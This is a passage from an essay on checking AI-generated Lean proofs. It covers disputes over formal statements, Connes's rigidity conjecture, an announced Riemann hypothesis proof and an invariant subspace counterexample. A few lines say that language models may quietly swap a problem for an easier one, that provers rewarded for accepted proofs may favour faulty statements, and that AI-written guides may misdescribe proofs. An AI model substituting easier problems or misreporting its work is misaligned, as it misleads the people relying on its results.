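| Spherical codes | 60 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 |
| Multicolor Ramsey numbers | 3 |
| Non-sofic groups | 3 |

The closest vector file, for example, defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP, a standard class of computational problems. If either definition is wrong, the theorem may not be about hardness in the usual sense. A reader therefore has to know the subject and Lean well enough to compare each definition with the usual one.

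Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, but they don't report how many of the 218 had a counterpart in Mathlib. Mathlib has very little material in some areas. Fountoulakis and colleagues found that only 13 of its roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas concern numerical analysis. Producers who work in such areas have to write some definitions themselves.

Kallel and El Louadi argue more broadly, as DeMillo and Lipton do, that cheap proofs make expert attention the scarce resource. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten results would cost about $2,000, but Kallel and El Louadi think nothing will make checking the statements cheaper, because that work requires expertise.

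This describes August 2026 reasonably well, but it probably overstates the long-term problem. Once experts have checked a definition and added it to Mathlib, later theorems that use it need less reading. AI readers may also find some mistakes before a specialist looks. Kallel and El Louadi base their argument on two cases from one company, and they acknowledge that the repository's "agent-reviewed" label doesn't prove no person read the statements. OpenAI says its staff helped with the formalization and that it takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

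### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Their main example is the Lean proof that Connes's rigidity conjecture is false. Every group has a group von Neumann algebra, which is an algebra of operators built from the group, but different groups can have the same algebra. For example, the two groups with four elements have the same algebra. One works like a clock with four hours, where a one-hour step takes four repetitions to return to the start. The other works like a pair of light switches, where making the same change twice undoes it.

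Alain Connes conjectured that this can't happen for certain infinite groups. According to Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, he proposed that the algebra determines a countable group if the group is ICC and has Kazhdan's property (T). A group is ICC if it is infinite and every element g other than the identity has infinitely many conjugates hgh⁻¹. Property (T) means, roughly, that whenever the group acts on a space of vectors and almost fixes one of them, it completely fixes some nonzero vector.

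Zhou (2026) explains OpenAI's construction in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*. It combines a group H with a second group D, whose elements H moves around. In D the order of multiplication doesn't matter. One choice of D has elements that take four repetitions to return to the start, and another choice has none. H has no such elements either, so the two combined groups are different. But the algebra depends only on a space built from D and on how H moves the points of that space, and these match for the two choices. OpenAI's version gives an infinite family of different groups that all have the same algebra.

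Within a day of the August announcement, a critique claimed that these groups aren't ICC, in which case the conjecture wouldn't apply to them and they wouldn't be counterexamples. The condition does need checking. The elements of D commute with one another, so the conjugates of an element of D are just the elements that H sends it to. If H sent some non-identity element of D to only finitely many elements, the group wouldn't be ICC.

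A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and commentators pointed to an apparent error in the critique's group theory. They also questioned its origin, because the text looked machine-written and the institution named on it appeared to exist only as a website. Kallel and El Louadi report that some people settled the matter for themselves by asking language models who was right. After four weeks, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had read the 223-line formal statement and publicly explained what it meant.

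They describe the dispute as being about whether the lemmas used to prove the ICC condition apply to the groups OpenAI constructed, and think that reading the formal statement can't settle this. That seems wrong, because by their own account the statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. If the proof had used a lemma about the wrong kind of group, the types wouldn't have matched and the kernel would have rejected it. To defeat the formal theorem, a critic would have to find a faulty definition or a bug in the checker. The prose manuscript could still contain an error even if the formal theorem is correct.

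Kallel and El Louadi raise a better question about property (T). Lean arranges types in levels, and OpenAI's definition considers only spaces of vectors on the same level as the group. Leaving out the higher levels should not change which countable groups have the property. If a countable group lacks it, a countable set of vectors is enough to show this, and the space they generate has a copy on the lowest level. A published review of the statement could include a short argument like this.

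Other work has since made it much clearer that the conjecture is false. Zhou had a preliminary proof by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement, and found the construction mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI agents. The construction keeps H and D the same and changes only how H acts on D. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi, August) quotes Levent Alpöge as saying that Claude Fable had also solved the problem within a day, without internet access. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal proofs that AI systems maintain, lists a "conditional" formalization of Zhou's counterexample, which presumably assumes some of the needed results.

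In September, Sienicki and Sienicki concluded that OpenAI's argument was no longer the only evidence that the conjecture is false. However, Zhou gives only one pair of groups, and Sienicki and Sienicki found no independent reproduction of OpenAI's infinite family. Sorin Popa had asked in 2013 whether only finitely many groups of this kind can share an algebra. Weisstein lists this related question as answered, but the answer relies on OpenAI's infinite family. The evidence for that family is still OpenAI's manuscript, its Lean proof and one favorable human report.

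### How often do translations go wrong?

The error rate depends on the subject and on what counts as an error. In the MechGeo team's tests, about a third of the AI-translated olympiad problems were false as written, and so were 14% of the translations that experts had judged faithful. Buzzard's figures for OpenAI's October release suggest that about 13% of the manuscripts with Lean code had code that didn't state the main theorem. The 13% includes code that correctly states something else from the paper, so not all of it is mistranslation.

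The geometry figures probably undercount bad translations, because the MechGeo program found them by looking for counterexamples. The faulty statements about primes are all true, so they have no counterexamples and a search like MechGeo's would miss them. A producer rewarded for accepted proofs would also have an incentive to prefer such statements.

Jones (2026) warns in a mailing-list post, *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, that a language model may replace a problem with an easier one and never prove that the two are equivalent. He prefers models that display their reasoning because he can then see how they have interpreted his question and which simplifications they have made.

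Even a faithful translation can cause confusion if people describe the theorem too broadly. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore compare the formal theorem with the published one, and the published theorem with the advertised achievement. On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. As Gusev and Bernal Neira explain, the result is about a fluid pushed by an outside force, while most people use "the Navier-Stokes problem" to mean the versions without such a force. Later that month, reviewers were still checking the 166-page report, including whether its Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

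### Agreeing on the statement first

The best time to check a formal statement is before anyone has proved it, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. The Formal Conjectures project, which Google DeepMind started in 2025, collects Lean statements of open problems. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* page invites people to report and correct "misformalisations". Correcting a statement years before a proof arrives takes little work and can prevent someone from proving the wrong theorem.

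Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* uses a similar approach for a benchmark. Its organizers review each new problem and prefer those that Mathlib's existing definitions can mostly express, with perhaps a page of extra setup. The instructions on Reservoir for one such problem put the statement in a challenge file, separate from the solver's work. OpenAI's August release also had challenge files, which made the statements much easier to find and read, but OpenAI supplied them itself, so they weren't an independent account of what the theorems should be.

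Public registries could help readers find out what someone has actually proved. Kim Morrison launched one for Lean-verified mathematics, Palomar, in August 2026. Another project, Tau Ceti, began collecting AI-written Lean mathematics in July 2026. People decide what Tau Ceti should cover, and AI reviewers look for faults using published criteria. Such reviewers could, with little effort, test definitions on examples and look for assumptions that cannot be satisfied. As with AI graders of prose proofs, their approval is weaker evidence than a specific fault they find.

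Kallel and El Louadi propose that producers disclose which definitions are their own, and that journals name the person who checked the formal statement. They also suggest four levels of assurance. At the first, only a kernel has checked the proof. At the second, the producer has also separated the statements so that others can review them. At the third, a named expert has checked the statement, and at the fourth, someone has explained in print why it matches the informal theorem. They place OpenAI's August release at the second level. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes close to the fourth, because Loeffler and Stoll have published an account of Mathlib's zeta function.

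## What does a machine-checked proof leave for human readers to do?

Once experts have approved a theorem's formal statement and several checkers have accepted its proof, there is little reason to doubt the theorem. But a reader may still have no idea why it is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, days after the Riemann hypothesis was certified, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Some mathematicians and philosophers think a proof that nobody understands fails at its main purpose. Others think certainty about a theorem is valuable by itself, and that understanding can come later.

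### Does an informal proof stand for a formal one?

The disagreement goes back to an older question about what makes a prose proof good. Prose proofs leave out steps and often contain small mistakes, yet mathematicians usually come to agree on which ones work. According to De Toffoli and Duede, the standard explanation is that someone could in principle turn a good prose proof into a complete formal one. The philosopher Jody Azzouni's 2004 version of this idea, the derivation-indicator view, holds that a prose proof convinces experts by indicating that a derivation (a formal proof) exists.

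Yacin Hamami has made the idea more precise. On his account, a proof is rigorous if a trained mathematician could translate it into a formal proof by routine work, breaking each step into smaller ones until only basic rules remain. A step that needs a new idea fails this test, but in the proof about even numbers, the step from 2j + 2k to 2(j + k) passes because it follows from the distributive law.

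Jeremy Avigad has asked how a few pages of prose can be a reliable sign of a derivation with perhaps millions of steps, when one bad step would invalidate it. He answers that mathematicians organize their proofs to limit this risk. For example, they divide a proof into parts they can check separately and follow the pattern of earlier proofs that worked.

Mathematicians get their methods and concepts from proofs, and a list of true statements doesn't contain them. Yehuda Rav made this argument in 1999 against the conclusion that a reader with a formal proof needs nothing more, which seems to follow if an informal proof is only a sign that a formal one exists. He imagined a computer called Pythiagora that anyone could use to find out whether a mathematical statement is true, and thought it would be a disaster for mathematics. A Lean file does contain a whole argument, but a reader who can't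 follow 17 million lines of it learns little more than that the theorem is true.

It is also unclear which formal derivation an informal proof is supposed to indicate. The even-number theorem has one formal proof that defines "even" with 2 * k and another that uses r + r, and the informal proof doesn't favor either. Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that a proof can contribute to knowledge without being formalizable, and that being formalizable isn't enough for it to contribute. Kempe's false proof of the four color theorem supports the first claim, because later mathematicians built on its method even though nobody could formalize the proof as it stands.

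Early in his career, the mathematician William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that other people left the field. In a 1994 essay he partly blamed his papers, which gave readers the results but little of the thinking behind them. Tao quotes the essay's conclusion that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics.

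### Belief from reading and belief from checking

De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that experts can understand its ideas and pass them on. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without understanding the main ideas that make it true, so this requirement hardly needed stating. The Riemann proof falls short of this standard, however many checkers accept it.

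Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis reached a similar conclusion in 1979 by asking how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* describes the written proof as only a beginning. Colleagues discuss it, referees read it, and others restate it and use it in their own work. Mistakes tend to be found along the way, so a theorem that survives deserves belief. The three computer scientists thought that formal proofs of program correctness would never go through this process because they were too long and dull for anyone to read.

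The Riemann proof only partly fits this account. Experts were confident in it within a day, before anyone could have read it. But people had already spent years using Lean, attacking its kernel and reviewing Mathlib's definitions, so the tools had been through the social process even though the proof hadn't. People also tried to read the proof despite its length.

Leonardo de Moura has long promoted Lean as a way for people to build on strangers' proofs without having to trust them. For that purpose, a theorem is useful as soon as the checkers accept it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then", and that the proof establishes all their conclusions.

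The Miller-Rabin test for primes shows how useful this can be. A reader of a published test had to take the producer's word that the bases were random. In 1990 Eric Bach proved that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every odd composite number n fails the test for some base below 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 40-digit number, that means trying at most about 17,000 bases, with no random choices and nobody to trust. Bach's result no longer needs its "if", and a programmer can use it without knowing anything about how Claude's argument works. (A test from 2002 never needed the hypothesis, but it is much slower in practice.)

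GeekWeek's *Wyścig o milion dolarów z AI* (2026) quotes the number theorist James Maynard as saying that the proof doesn't do much for him yet, because he never doubted the hypothesis. Many of his colleagues presumably also believed it already but lacked an explanation of why it is true.

### The Riemann proof in outline

By early December experts could describe the strategy of the proof, but they were still working through its hardest part.

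According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Levent Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method gives an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. It uses a polynomial that is zero several times at every solution, just as (x − 1)³ is zero three times at 1. A polynomial of degree d can't be zero more than d times in total, so if the degree is 1,000 and the polynomial is zero ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

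Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge instead used a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. In the announcement, which thezvi quotes, Alpöge credits Claude with the idea that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have about √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge warned that his description of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

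The end of the proof is easier to follow. Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into three stages:

1. A long calculation in number theory gives an upper limit for certain sums over primes. On arbitrarily late stretches of numbers x, the sums stay below a bound only slightly larger than √x.
2. Standard analysis shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would break this limit.
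3. A known symmetry of the zeta function then puts all the remaining zeros exactly on the line with real part 1/2.

The second stage works because each zero adds a kind of wave to the sums, and the wave from a zero with real part b grows like xᵇ. If b were 0.7, the wave would grow like x⁰·⁷, which is about 250 million when x is 10¹², while √x is a million. The wave would eventually rise above the limit. The weights in the sums are positive, so the contributions of a single zero can't cancel out.

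Proof checkers have separately confirmed that the first stage implies the hypothesis. A reader can therefore study the last two stages in isolation, knowing that all the remaining difficulty is in the first.

Readers' understanding stops at that first stage. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) links to a 265-page guide that he produced with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide works through the simplest case in full, but it reduces the upper limit to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't completely prove any of them. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of the modern Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects distant parts of mathematics.

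### Shorter code and longer prose

On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two much shorter Lean versions. The compact one proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 of the original's length. Rubinstein checked it within a day using six kernels, all of which accepted it. One advantage of starting from a formal proof is that anyone can cut or reorganize it and then run the checkers to see whether it still works, whereas someone who shortens a prose proof may introduce a mistake without noticing.

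Other people have been turning the code into prose. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two detailed reconstructions, neither of which has had a full independent human review. McBurnett mentions a much shorter account that Jimmie Adriazola prepared with Claude.

| Version | Length | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's Lean code | 17.4 million lines | An explanation |
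| Sernau's readable Lean code | 300,000 lines | An explanation in ordinary prose |
| Prose from the rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | Full human review |
| Naskręcki's prose version | 1,155 pages | Full human review |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Proofs of thirteen hypotheses |
| Adriazola's account | 73 pages | Proofs of the steps it takes on trust |

None of these is both complete and short enough for one person to check in a reasonable time. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. A team in Zagreb has used its own AI system to write up the whole proof in prose. Srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that this was apparently the first such account. The team's lead author, Siniša Slijepčević, thinks the new version has a much clearer logical structure.

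AI systems wrote much of the prose in these guides, and the Lean kernel checks only the code. A guide could therefore misdescribe a correct proof and still read well. Naskręcki's atlas reduces this risk by linking each step to the Lean code behind it, but a person still has to judge whether the description matches the code.

It has also become harder to tell from a proof's reuse whether anyone understands it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis could treat reuse as a sign that mathematicians had absorbed an argument, but an AI system may be able to adapt an argument that no person has absorbed. Within ten days of the announcement, the AI company Axiom had extended the method to further families of number systems, assuming three published theorems.

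### A human proof with 940 pages

On the day that Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published on his blog a rival manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Masullo had written its 940 pages without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had spent months examining them.

McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then formalized the manuscript in Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Masullo had already said that the manuscript was far from ready.

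This case shows how far experts can get into an intelligible proof without settling whether it works. It isn't a counterexample to De Toffoli and Duede's view, because they don't claim that a readable argument must be correct. Besides rejecting the manuscript, the formalization identified exactly which step Masullo and his readers would need to prove.

### Five pages on invariant subspaces

On December 2 Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude together with a 3,753-line Lean version of its proof. The proof settles the invariant subspace problem, which is about operators, rules that turn vectors into other vectors. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For example, spinning a globe leaves the line through its poles in place.

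The problem is whether the same is true in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space that still has lengths and angles. More exactly, does every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space have a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space? Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none.

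Chip's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction. It starts with finite-dimensional blocks on which the operator is nilpotent, meaning that applying it enough times gives zero. A simple example shifts the entries of a list:

(a, b, c) → (0, a, b) → (0, 0, a) → (0, 0, 0)

Every operator on a complex space of finite dimension two or more has an invariant subspace of this kind, so no finite block can be the counterexample. The construction therefore joins larger and larger blocks, with small adjustments along the way, and the invariant subspaces disappear only in the limit.

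An operator theorist can follow this in the paper and see how each adjustment helps. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and Cătălin Badea published a longer walkthrough within days.

The Lean version lets people check the proof even if they know no operator theory. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the site rebuilt the code and ran three checkers, all of which accepted it. The site also removed the word "closed" from the statement, and Lean rejected the proof, as it should, because the theorem is false without that word. Applying the operator T repeatedly to any nonzero vector x gives Tx, T²x and so on, and the finite combinations of these vectors form an invariant subspace too small to be the whole space.

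Certainty mattered more here than for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had disagreed about the answer. In 2023 Per Enflo and Charles Neville had each posted a paper claiming that every such operator does have an invariant subspace. The Lean proof means that each paper must contain a mistake, but it doesn't show where. Human readers still have to find the mistakes and decide whether anything in the two papers can be saved.

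A journal was still reviewing Claude's paper in early December. But the release of the paper and its code comes close to satisfying everyone in the debate, since skeptics could run the code while specialists read the paper. This was possible because the argument is short, and nobody yet knows whether the Riemann proof has a similarly short version.

### From 49 pages to half a page

One encouraging precedent involves OpenAI's 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which was among its October results. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the zeros need only stay a fixed distance away from the line with real part 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the company's papers on it horribly written. A few weeks later, according to Superinteressante, he said he had summarized the argument in half a page.

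Half a page for a specialist probably leaves out much that other readers would need, but it shows that the length of an AI-written proof can be a poor guide to how much there is to understand. Alpöge expects the Riemann proof to shrink in the same way, and admits that his code contains a lot of unnecessary material.

Specialists may not be able to condense the Riemann proof as much as the quasi-Riemann proof. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating explains that the quasi-Riemann proof combined ideas people had already toyed with. His first impression of the Riemann proof was that it works quite differently. Specialists can summarize familiar ideas in a few words, but they have to learn new ones first.

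### Who gets credit for explaining?

Radziwiłł also worries that companies will produce theorems in bulk and leave the analysis to people who get no recognition for it. Tao proposes giving mathematicians less credit for being first to prove something and more for digestion, by which he means exposition, refereeing, publication and what he calls canonicalization. In this last stage, which can take decades, mathematicians give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof" and work it into the textbooks. Tao considers this stage the most valuable, and notes that AI systems learned their mathematics from its products.

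AI systems can help with exposition, but Tao warns that their writing may be too smooth. A human author who struggled with a step often leaves signs of it, such as an apologetic remark or a lemma proved with unusual care, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Bryce Kerr, a mathematician in Australia, avoids this problem by not reading AI-written papers directly. He asks an AI system for the new ideas and the overall picture, then tries to fill in the details himself.

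Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that no person can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge couldn't have met this standard in November. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* quotes Conrad, who called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. It also quotes Andrew Granville, who thought Alpöge should have written a readable account first.

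The rule seems right for journals, whose readers need someone to answer their questions, but it is a weaker reason to keep a checked proof private. Rubinstein and the Zagreb team could start work right away because the code was public, and they knew the theorem was true before they spent weeks explaining it. But Anthropic's staff needed only five days to produce a version 230 times shorter. Waiting that long to release the proof would have done little harm and saved other people a lot of trouble.

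### What the Clay Institute requires

According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prize only if mathematicians generally accept the proof and at least two years have passed since its publication. The wait gives people time to read the proof, and whoever wrote the rules evidently expected acceptance to come from that reading. For the Riemann hypothesis, most of the acceptance came from proof checkers instead, within days.

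The institute hasn't decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The only prize so far shows how much other people's explanations can count. Grigori Perelman posted his papers on the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted them to a journal. Several teams wrote out the proof in full, and in 2010 the institute offered him the prize, which he turned down. As of early December 2026, no journal had published a complete, readable account of the Riemann proof, so the two-year wait can't end before December 2028.
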